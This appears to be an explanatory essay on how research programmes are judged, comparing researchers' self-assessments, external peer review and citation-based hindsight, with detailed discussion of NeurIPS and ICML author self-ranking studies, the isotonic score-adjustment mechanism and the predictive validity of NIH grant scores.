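# Self-Assessment and External Review in Judging Whether Research Programmes Succeed

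## What self-assessment, external review and hindsight each measure

Research evaluation means judging how well a study, a researcher or a research programme has done. A programme is a set of connected projects that one group pursues over several years to answer a common question. Governments, charities and companies use these judgements to decide which groups to fund next, usually long before anyone can see where the research led.

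In an invented example, a foundation funds a group of fifteen researchers, who report to it each January. This year they cover ten projects, call eight of them successes and ask for another three years of funding. The foundation's grants officer cannot repeat the experiments and has perhaps a day to decide.

The officer has a self-assessment, which is a judgement of research by the people who did it or by the body that ran it. Two professors from elsewhere could also read the group's papers. This would be external review, a judgement of a proposal, a paper or a whole programme by people outside the group. An assistant could count the group's publications and the citations to them; measures built from such counts are called bibliometrics. Or the foundation could wait ten years and see what came of the research. This hindsight judgement would draw on the most information, but it would come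 far too late for the renewal.

### What "success" can mean

"Eight successes" is ambiguous. The group may mean that it did what it promised in the grant application, that other researchers took up the results, or that the work is technically good, with sound experiments and claims that hold up when someone repeats the experiments. Some readers will care only about practical effect, such as a drug that works or a machine that fails less often.

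A research programme can do well on one of stated aims, technical quality and influence while doing badly on another. A group that promised a dataset by June and delivered it in May has met its aim, even if nobody uses the data. A careful study that finds no effect can be excellent and have no followers, while a flawed paper can gather hundreds of citations from people correcting it. A group and its reviewers can therefore disagree about a programme without either being wrong, because they may be judging different things. Groups tend to write about stated aims in their progress reports because the grant agreement calls for that, while reviewers look mostly at technical quality. Citation counts measure influence and little else. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) concluded in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with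 important limitations, and found no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society.

### Four properties of a judgement

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same work agree. Validity is how well a judgement tracks what the judge wants to measure. Two reviewers who both score papers by the fame of the journal will agree almost perfectly, but their scores may be unrelated to the quality of the science.

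The other two properties, calibration and discrimination, matter most for self-assessment. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often things happen. If someone is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the projects they give a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to tell better work from worse, even if every rating is too high. Suppose the group had estimated the chance of success for each of thirty projects, and the foundation later learned how they turned out. Suppose also that an outside reviewer knew only the base rate, the share of comparable projects that succeed, and so gave every project a 40% chance.

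| Projects | Group's stated chance | Reviewer's stated chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weakest | 50% | 40% | 2 succeeded (20%) |
| Ten in the middle | 70% | 40% | 4 succeeded (40%) |
| Ten strongest | 90% | 40% | 6 succeeded (60%) |

The group's estimates are all 30 percentage points too high, but they rank the three sets correctly. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated (12 of 30 is 40%) but doesn't help in choosing between projects. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The group scores 0.303 and the reviewer 0.240, so the reviewer does better on the raw numbers. Subtracting 30 points from each of the group's estimates lowers its score to 0.213, which is better than the reviewer's.

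The group's forecasts are therefore more informative, but only to a reader who knows how much they are inflated. A reader could estimate this from a series of the group's past forecasts and their outcomes, but not from a single annual report. The correction also applies only to that group. If a second group inflates its forecasts by only 10 points, its "60%" project has a real chance of 50%, while the first group's "70%" project has a real chance of 40%. An officer who compares the raw figures will fund the worse project. If a group inflates its weakest projects most, rather than all of them equally, its forecasts will also be less reliable for ranking its own projects.

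### What insiders know, and what bends their judgement

Members of a research group know how many runs failed before the one in the paper, which results only one student can reproduce, and which parts of the plan they quietly dropped. Little of this is published, so a candid insider should be able to judge whether the programme is succeeding better than any outsider can.

There is some evidence that researchers rank their own work sensibly. In *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016) showed researchers at three American universities pairs of papers and asked which of the two had more influence on their own research. When both papers were their own, respondents picked the more cited one 61% of the time, and nearly 75% of the time when the gap was 50 citations or more. When both were highly cited papers by other people, they picked the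 more cited one only 51% of the time. But when the choice was between one of their own papers and a top-cited paper by someone else, they chose their own 61% of the time, although it was the more cited of the two in only 0.5% of cases.

This looks much like the invented group in the table, which ranked its own work fairly well but rated it generously overall. However, fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. Researchers can also reasonably name their own earlier papers when asked what influenced their research, and they often know their own citation counts, which would by itself produce some of the agreement.

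Insiders know their programme, but they also need the next grant, have years of attachment to an idea, and control what goes into the report. Education research suggests how much these factors together may inflate results. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same teaching programmes by different parties. When the developer ran or paid for the study, the average effect was 1.7 times what independent evaluators found. Wolf and colleagues could not determine why, though they found signs that developers withhold disappointing results.

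The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covered an earlier draft, describes how developers can make their programmes look more effective. They may relabel a failed trial as a "pilot" and file it away, drop struggling pupils from the group that received the programme while keeping such pupils in the comparison group, or devise their own test of what the programme teaches. Wolf told the outlet that she suspected some fraud but mostly saw people who believed in their products. A progress report can likewise mislead a grants officer through its choice of projects and measures, even if every sentence is true and sincere.

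Researchers' reports of their own work tend to be too favourable, even on matters that anyone could check. In *The Researchers’ View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of scientists who experiment on live animals, 44% said they had reported random assignment in their latest paper, but systematic reviews of the published literature put the rate at 27%. For calculating the sample size in advance, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. Careful researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would explain part of the gap.

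### Self-rating in general

Psychologists have studied self-rating for decades, mostly in fields other than science. In *Flawed Self-Assessment* (2004), Dunning, Heath and Suls reviewed research on health, education and the workplace and found that people's ratings of their own skill correlate only modestly with their performance and are on average too high. People also expect to finish projects sooner than they do. Others sometimes predict a person's results better than the person does. In a 1989 study of trainee surgeons, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self*, ratings by peers and supervisors correlated strongly with the trainees' exam results, while the trainees' own ratings hardly correlated with them at all.

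A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation; the correlation between sex and height is about 0.7. *Picture Imperfect*, Scientific American's retelling of the review for general readers, reports correlations between self-rating and performance of 0.47 in athletics, about 0.20 for complex tasks at work and 0.04 for managerial competence. Athletes get immediate, clear feedback from their coaches, while the feedback managers get is occasional, late and ambiguous.

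The largest body of workplace evidence shows a similar pattern. *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) pooled 115 samples with 37,752 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between employees' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after statistical correction. In Western samples, employees rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. The correlation measures agreement, and supervisors make mistakes too, so the low figure does not by itself show who was wrong.

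Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses that compared self-ratings with test scores, grades or supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.29. It was higher for specific self-ratings than for global ones (0.28 against 0.18) and for simple tasks than for highly complex ones (0.32 against 0.20), though Zell and Krizan did not test these differences formally. The correlation was almost the same whether people rated themselves after the task (0.29) or before it (0.27). Zell and Krizan also point out that a correlation does not show whether people overrate or underrate themselves. These figures are therefore evidence about discrimination but not about calibration.

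Research has most of the features associated with inaccurate self-rating, including complexity and slow feedback. But a group reporting on a named project is making a specific judgement, and people make specific judgements more accurately than general ones. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 is probably a fair first guess for a group the funder knows nothing else about, but it is only a first guess because these studies concern individuals' skills rather than programmes.

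Scientists seem to overrate themselves too. Ni, Basson and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals*, asked more than 4,700 authors to compare the quality of their research with that of their peers, and 86.7% chose "good" or "excellent" while 1.0% chose "fair" or "poor". Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden. About 44% thought they followed good research practice more than others in their field, and fewer than 1% thought they followed it less.

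Insiders sometimes know how long similar projects take but do not use that knowledge in their forecasts. Scientific American describes a group of academics who had to predict how long their revision of a school curriculum would take. The most pessimistic guess was about two and a half years. When asked, one member then conceded that such groups usually needed at least seven years, if they finished at all. This group took eight years.

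### What outsiders add, and what they miss

An outside reviewer has little or no stake in whether the group's funding is renewed, and can compare the group's work with other work they have seen. But the reviewer sees only what the group wrote down, spends a few hours on it, and may know the specialty only from working in a related field.

These strengths conflict because the people who know a topic best also tend to care about it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, and found reviewers both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work. Excluding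 these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects, as measured by later citations, by around 3%, so their knowledge narrowly outweighs their bias.

External reviewers may also belong to the same field as the group they assess. In the Swedish survey, 29% of researchers rated their own field above others for good practice, and about 8% rated it below. If a specialty overrates its own work, reviewers from that specialty will share the error.

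Reviewers' scores also contain random error. In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) analysed 716 biomedical papers that two experts had each scored independently. The two experts gave the same score 47% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance, and their scores correlated at 0.36. If a score is merit plus random error, the correlation between two judges is $r = V_m/(V_m + V_e)$, where $V_m$ is the variance in merit and $V_e$ is the variance of the error. With $r = 0.36$, the error variance is about 1.8 times the variance in merit. Averaging over $n$ independent reviewers divides that ratio by $n$, which is why it helps to ask three people instead of one.

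Even this may overstate how well the reviewers judged merit. Their scores correlated more strongly with the standing of the journal (0.48) than with each other. With the journal's standing held constant, the correlation between the two reviewers' scores fell to 0.15. If the correlation with journal standing is entirely due to bias, the error variance is about 5.5 times the variance in merit. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki place the true ratio between the two estimates.

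### Why no yardstick is final

Neither counting citations nor waiting reliably settles a dispute between a group and its reviewers. Each citation reflects an author's choice to mention one paper and not another, and luck plays a large part in the total. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki estimate that the random part of citation counts varies at least 1.5 times as much as merit does. Citations also depend partly on the earlier judgements. A paper in a prestigious journal collects more of them than an equally good paper elsewhere, so a referee who lets a paper in contributes to the success that later seems to confirm the referee's judgement. Comparisons between reviewers' scores and later results also usually leave out the work that reviewers rejected, which weakens the correlation (range restriction).

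Hindsight also has limits as a measure of success. In 2013 a team asked more than 350 chemists to choose up to three of the most significant papers among 52 from a 2003 issue of a leading chemistry journal. Chemistry World's *Survey highlights difference between paper metrics and the actual significance of research* reported that their choices only partly matched the citation counts. Both measures drew on ten years of hindsight, and there is no higher standard for deciding which was right. Hindsight also mainly covers research that attracted money and staff, because sound ideas that nobody funded leave little evidence.

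Self-assessment, external review and hindsight can still be useful. Agreement among them is much stronger evidence when each judgement was reached independently than when the reviewers read only the group's own account. A funder using any of them wants to know the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the programme succeeded than if it did not.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. The final test of its methods may come only once those more capable systems are in use, so for now funders must judge most of the work without hindsight.

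## Machine-learning authors' rankings of their own papers

Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, has some of the best evidence on how well researchers judge their own work. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. Thousands of papers arrive at the same deadline, and many authors submit several. Organisers can therefore ask authors what they think of each paper before any reviewer has read it, then compare the answers with the reviews and later with citations. Researchers have done this on a large scale at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) in 2021 and at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) in 2023.

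### Authors' forecasts at NeurIPS 2021

*How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh et al., 2024) reports a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, who submitted roughly 9,000 papers. A few days after the submission deadline, the researchers asked each author for the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers, and mentioned that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, and NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of the papers.

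Authors who gave a paper a chance of 35% or less were about right. Above 35%, the forecasts had no relation to the outcome, so papers given a 90% chance did no better than papers given a 50% chance. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. Giving every paper a 25% chance would have scored about 0.19, and giving every paper a 70% chance would have scored about 0.39, so authors as a group gained nothing by giving different papers different numbers. Authors senior enough to oversee other reviewers did a little better, at 0.33, but that is still much worse than giving every paper a 25% chance.

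The authors did better at ranking their own papers. Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordering the papers by the author's stated probabilities gave almost the same result. The stated probabilities were therefore somewhat useful for comparing papers by the same author, even though they were nearly useless for comparing papers by different authors. One would expect this if authors inflate their forecasts by different amounts, as the two invented groups did in the previous section.

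Authors don't always expect reviewers to agree with how they rank their own papers. Among pairs of papers that an author ranked and gave different chances of acceptance, the author gave the lower chance to the paper they considered better in 7% of cases.

Co-authors, who know a paper as well as anyone, also disagreed. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of jointly written papers, they chose opposite orders 32% of the time. Suppose that every pair has one correct order and that each co-author independently finds it with probability $p$. They would then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and 32% disagreement implies $p = 0.8$. This probably overestimates their accuracy, because co-authors discuss their work and are likely to share some mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues also raise the possibility that papers have no objective order.

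After the first reviews came back, about half of the responses also reported a changed view of the paper's contribution. Even among papers that NeurIPS later rejected, more than 30% of responses reported a higher opinion of the paper. Some of these authors may have learned something from a reviewer, and others may just have been relieved that the criticism was mild. The true share was probably lower, because only 12% of eligible authors answered this question and some with bad reviews had already withdrawn.

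The response rate for the acceptance forecasts was also low, at 27%. Rastogi and colleagues promised confidentiality, but authors who feared that reviewers would see their forecasts had a reason to exaggerate. Such exaggeration seems unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

### Two committees judging the same papers

When an author's ranking conflicts with the conference's decision, the reviewers may be wrong. NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Before they saw the results, the chairs had guessed 25% and 20%.

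NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. The committees agreed least about the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

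Many of these disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever committee had given them higher scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

These figures provide a benchmark for the authors' 34% rate of disagreement with the NeurIPS decisions. Given one paper that the first committee accepted and one that it rejected, the 2021 rates imply that a second committee would make the same two decisions about 42% of the time, reverse both about 8% of the time, and accept both or reject both the remaining 50% of the time. If a coin toss settles those ties, the second committee disagrees with the first about 33% of the time. The comparison is rough, since a real committee could break ties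 with its scores, and two papers by one author are probably closer in quality than two random papers. But authors' rankings of their own papers seem to predict the decision about as well as a second committee's accept-or-reject decisions alone would.

Individual reviewers' scores are noisier still. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score from 2014 into a part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, a part reflecting the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. The shared part and the remainder had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so after adjusting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

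Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores with seven years of citations. The correlation was essentially zero among the 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05) and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, although the narrower range of scores among accepted papers would weaken that correlation anyway. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), which Cortes and Lawrence suspect reflected how clearly the papers were written.

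Both experiments took place before reviewers had capable large language models (LLMs). Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports a randomised comparison at ICML 2026 between reviewers who were barred from using LLMs and reviewers who could use them in limited ways. The difference in policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey said they had used an LLM anyway, so the experiment compares two policies rather than reviewing with and without AI.

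### The ICML 2023 rankings and later citations

The NeurIPS survey compared authors' judgements with reviewers' decisions, which were partly luck. Data from ICML 2023 allow a comparison of authors' judgements with what happened to their papers afterwards. Just after the deadline, *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked all authors with two or more submissions to rank them by quality, and told them that the rankings would not affect any decision. Of the 4,505 eligible authors, 1,342 submitted rankings, which covered 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

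Reviewers mildly agreed with authors' rankings of their own papers. Before authors replied to their reviews, the papers they ranked highest averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. ICML accepted 38% of the highest-ranked papers and 26% of the lowest-ranked ones.

The authors were also far better calibrated than those at NeurIPS, probably because the question was comparative. On average, they gave a 36.6% chance that reviewers would score their bottom-ranked paper at least as high as their top-ranked one. This happened to 42.2% of them, so they were still overconfident, by 5.6 percentage points.

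Su, Collina and colleagues (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025) then counted the citations the papers received between July 2023 and November 2024. They could match 1,527 of the submissions, from 797 authors, to records in a citation database. For each author with several accepted papers, they compared the one the author ranked highest with the one ranked lowest. They did the same for authors with several rejected papers, and repeated both comparisons using the reviewers' scores instead of the author's ranking.

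| How each author's papers were split | Accepted papers: mean citations, high and low | p-value | Rejected papers: mean citations, high and low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.36 and 13.82 | 0.009 | 12.41 and 6.36 | 0.0008 |
| Final review score | 25.58 and 17.64 | 0.13 | 9.99 and 9.15 | 0.65 |
| Review score before the author's reply | 23.62 and 18.18 | 0.30 | 9.98 and 8.70 | 0.49 |

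The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the split had no relation to citations. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and only the result for the authors' rankings meets that standard.

The papers that authors ranked highest received about twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest, whether ICML accepted or rejected them. The typical difference was smaller, with medians among accepted papers of 8 citations for the highest-ranked and 6 for the lowest-ranked. Most of the gap in the averages comes from a few highly cited papers, which authors often ranked first. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author.

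Seventeen of the 22 papers were at least one author's first choice. This is clearly better than chance but much less impressive than it looks, because many of these authors ranked only two or three papers, so a large share of all papers were somebody's first choice. If no author reported a tie for first place, the 797 authors put at most 797 of the 1,527 papers first, and chance alone would then make 11 or 12 of the 22 somebody's first choice. Papers with many co-authors also had more chances to be ranked first. Five of the 22 were at least one author's last choice.

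### Do self-rankings beat review scores?

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than reviewers' scores do. They base this largely on the table above, where one gap is significant and the other is not. But this doesn't show that the two gaps differ from each other. That requires a test of the difference between them, which Su and colleagues do not report.

The published p-values allow a rough version of the test. Among accepted papers, the gap is 13.5 citations for authors' rankings and 7.9 for final review scores, a difference of 5.6. The p-values imply a standard error of about 5 for each gap. If the chance errors in the two gaps are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be luck. Among rejected papers, the difference is 5.2 with a standard error of about 2.6, which is moderate evidence in the authors' favour.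 These figures are approximate because the same papers enter both gaps, so the errors are not strictly independent.

A single paper also has a large effect on the result for accepted papers. It had 979 citations, the most in the data. Its authors ranked it first, but the reviewers gave it a lower final score than the authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, this paper adds at least 3.5 citations to both the average for authors' favourites and the average for papers with low scores. If its citations were set to zero, the gap for authors' rankings would fall to about 10 and the gap for review scores would rise to about 11.4, which would put the reviewers slightly ahead. A fair evaluation shouldn't discard the paper, since finding rare successes is much of what a funder or conference wants. But one correct judgment is weak evidence that authors in general are better at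 finding them. The result for rejected papers depends less on any single paper, because none of them had more than 253 citations.

Range restriction also puts the reviewers at a disadvantage here, because their scores largely determined which papers were accepted, while the authors' rankings played no part. The results were closer for the 22 most-cited papers, which Su and colleagues did not separate into accepted and rejected. Authors had ranked 17 of them first, ICML had accepted 15, and 14 had the highest review score among an author's submissions.

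Authors may also have caused some of the citations that they seemed to predict. Someone who believes in a paper will present it more often, post about it, polish the code and cite it in later work. Su and colleagues checked several of these possibilities:

- Authors might have released their favourites earlier as preprints, which are versions posted online before publication. The average posting dates were only four days apart (4 March and 8 March 2023).
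- Authors might have cited their favourites more in their own later papers. The favourites still had more citations after Su and colleagues removed every citation from a paper with an author in common.
- Authors might have promoted their favourites at the conference. The favourites already had more than twice as many citations in the first two months after the conference opened, which Su and colleagues consider too soon for promotion there to have produced new papers.

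The last argument is the weakest. More than half of the papers were public before authors received their reviews, months before the conference, so authors had plenty of time to promote them online. Su and colleagues also found that the favourites had about twice as many "stars" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects they like, but promotion would increase those too.

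Sixteen months of citations also show only which papers caught on quickly, and authors may know which of their topics is fashionable. The comparison with reviewers could change over a longer period, but not necessarily in the reviewers' favour, since the 2014 NeurIPS scores were still poor predictors of citations after seven years. Su and colleagues have since collected rankings at ICML 2024 and 2025 and at NeurIPS 2025, and a replication would be more useful than any further analysis of the 2023 data.

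The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that an author's ranking adds information that review scores lack. When Su and colleagues looked only at papers with similar scores, the authors' favourites still received more citations. The ranking therefore seems to add something to the scores, though it is unclear which of the two is more accurate alone. Because each author ranks only their own papers, a ranking can't show whether one author's best paper is better than another author's worst.

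### Other fields

Radicchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 1,819 scientists from nearly all disciplines of the natural and social sciences. The scientists preferred their own work to top-cited papers, and this preference weakened only when the other paper had vastly more citations. When comparing two of their own papers, they tended to choose the more cited one, but they may have known the citation counts. The ICML study removes that doubt because participants ranked their papers before anyone had reviewed them.

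In *Citation rates and perceptions of scientific contribution*, Aksnes (2006) asked scientists to assess their own past publications and found that citation counts matched the assessments reasonably well. The match was closest for papers that the scientists considered either major or minor contributions. Aksnes judged citations unreliable for assessing a single article. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, had far more citations than their authors thought they deserved.

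Aksnes, Piro and Fossum (2023), in *Citation metrics covary with researchers’ assessments of the quality of their works*, later asked researchers to rate their papers separately for solidity, originality, scientific importance and value to society. All four ratings rose with citations. The link was strongest for scientific importance, but even there it was not very strong. The link was clearer when they grouped papers with similar ratings, as one would expect if both ratings and citations contain a lot of random error.

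The choice of database can also affect whether researchers' rankings of their own work match citation counts. In the survey *Self-evaluation*, 2,331 social scientists named their three best publications. Their first choices had more citations than their second and third choices in Scopus, which covers mainly journals, but not in Google Scholar, which has broader coverage. Scopus did not list 17% of the chosen publications. In fields where researchers write books or publish in languages other than English, a mismatch between self-assessment and citations may reflect the database's coverage more than the researcher's judgement.

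### Using rankings to adjust review scores

If authors know something about their papers that reviewers don't, a conference could try to use it. But authors want their papers accepted, so they have a reason to overrate them. Asking for a ranking prevents the crudest form of inflation, because an author cannot put every paper first. Su (2022), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, developed the isotonic mechanism, which changes the review scores as little as possible while making them fit the author's ranking.

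Write $y_i$ for the average review score of an author's $i$-th paper, numbering the papers from best to worst in the author's opinion. The adjusted scores $r_i$ are the solution to

$$\min_{r_1,\ldots,r_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 \geq r_2 \geq \cdots \geq r_n.$$

Suppose that papers A, B and C receive scores of 5, 7 and 4, and that the author ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. The scores for A and B conflict with the ranking. The smallest change that removes the conflict is to give both papers their average, so the adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 4. If the author had ranked them B, A, C, the scores would not have changed. An author's ranking can move points between papers, but the total always stays the same (16 here).

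Su proved that honest ranking is the author's best strategy if the author knows the true order of the papers and the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for each paper. The author's total benefit must also be the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each extra point of score must be worth at least as much as the one before it (a convex utility).

The condition on benefits can easily fail, because many researchers care mainly about how many of their papers get in, and the guarantee doesn't hold for them. Suppose an author expects scores of 8 and 5 for two papers, and the conference accepts anything above 6. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, so one paper gets in. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, both papers receive 6.5 and both get in. An author whose benefit was the sum of the squared scores would still prefer honesty, since $8^2 + 5^2 = 89$ while $6.5^2 +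 6.5^2 = 84.5$.

The condition that authors know the true order of their papers is also doubtful. Rastogi and colleagues point out that co-authors disagree a third of the time, so they cannot all know it. The mechanism can still be useful when authors are only partly right, but it is no longer mathematically guaranteed to improve scores, and its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

Su and colleagues tested this on the ICML 2023 data. For each paper, they picked one review at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. The other reviews are also noisy, so the underlying error probably fell by a larger percentage. But the benchmark is other reviewers' scores, which are not the same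 as merit. A conference can also average three or four reviews per paper, and an average has less error to remove than a single review.

ICML collected rankings for research in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and first used them in reviewing in 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that participation is optional and the rankings do not directly decide which papers are accepted. The conference calculates the gap between each paper's original score and its score adjusted using the author's ranking. It tells the senior reviewer in charge whether the gap is large, but not whether the ranking would raise or lower the score. The senior reviewer can then recruit another reviewer or re-examine the existing reviews.

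ICML combines co-authors' rankings by averaging their adjusted scores. Of the three methods tested, averaging reduced error the most in the 2023 data, but it is the only one that does not generally preserve the guarantee of honesty. This would matter a great deal if a conference used the adjusted scores to accept or reject papers, but it matters less while rankings only attract extra scrutiny.

In 2023, when the rankings had no consequences, only 59.4% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it affected decisions about their papers. A professor might rank a paper higher to help a student who needs a job, and an author might favour papers on which they are the first author. Conferences also recur every year, so authors could learn by trial and error how to exploit the rules. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept these concerns and say that only experiments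 in which rankings have consequences can settle them. They had a randomised experiment under way at ICML 2026 and expected to report its results later that year. The 2023 results come only from authors who had nothing to gain by distorting their rankings, but a research group that ranks its projects for a funder usually has a reason to do so.

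## Peer review scores and the later output of NIH grants

A funder's reviewers have a harder task than conference reviewers, because they judge proposed experiments rather than finished papers. The best data on how well they do it come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which considers more than 20,000 applications a year for new R01s, its most common type of grant. An R01 typically funds a single project for up to five years.

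### How NIH scores proposals

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe how NIH scores grant applications. NIH assigns each application to a study section, a committee of scientists from the relevant field. Three members read it in depth and give preliminary scores, and the committee usually discusses only the better-scoring half of its applications. After the discussion, all eligible members give a score. NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, which is the share of the committee's applications that scored at least as well, so a lower percentile is better.

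NIH's institutes fund applications roughly in percentile order until the money runs out. In 2007 and 2008 they funded about 95% of the applications in the best-scoring tenth, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and 17% overall.

NIH keeps the peer review scores of proposals, and scientists name their grants in the papers that result, so researchers can compare a proposal's score with the project's later output. Researchers can do this only for funded projects, since a rejected applicant may never do the work.

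### What the scores predict

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared peer review scores with later output for 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

Reviewers could achieve this without reading the proposals, just by favouring applicants who already publish a lot. Li and Agha tested this possibility by adding controls step by step.

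| What Li and Agha held constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Committee, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| The above and the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| All of the above and experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

About three quarters of the link between review scores and citations remains after all the controls. Reviewers seem to learn something from a proposal that the applicant's CV doesn't show, although they may also know things about the applicant that the controls miss, such as a good reputation among colleagues.

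The link between review scores and later output was strongest for the most-cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Li and Agha found no sign that reviewers were also screening out projects that led to little-cited papers. The NeurIPS organisers found the opposite in 2014, but NIH had already rejected most of the weak proposals before anyone could count citations.

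### Why a second analysis looked so different

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variance in citations. They also split the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half. When one grant is drawn at random from each half, the more-cited one has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

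A 15% difference in the average and 1% of the variance are nearly the same result, though the first sounds more useful. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574 because a few grants had thousands. Before any controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of roughly 0.09, and squaring that gives just under 1% of the variance. Li and Agha reported the change in the average, while Fang and colleagues reported how well the score predicts a single grant's output. An agency that funds thousands of projects will gain from a 15% difference in the average, but an officer choosing between two good proposals will barely notice it.

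Fang and colleagues also looked at a narrower band of scores, which introduces range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura give a classic example from pilot selection. The psychologist Robert Thorndike's screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in flight school when applicants were admitted regardless of score. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, because their scores were so similar that other differences between them mattered more.

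Range restriction explains little of the contrast between the two NIH analyses. Cutting the sample at the 20th percentile reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 10.2 to about 5.6, which should have weakened the correlation. But the relationship between scores and citations is steeper among the best scores. A one-point difference in percentile corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations in the band Fang and colleagues analysed and about 6 across all funded grants, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

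Range restriction matters much more if the question is how well reviewers sort the whole pool of applications. Write $r$ for the correlation among funded grants and $k$ for the standard deviation of scores in the whole pool divided by the standard deviation among funded grants. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in the whole pool is

$$R = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}.$$

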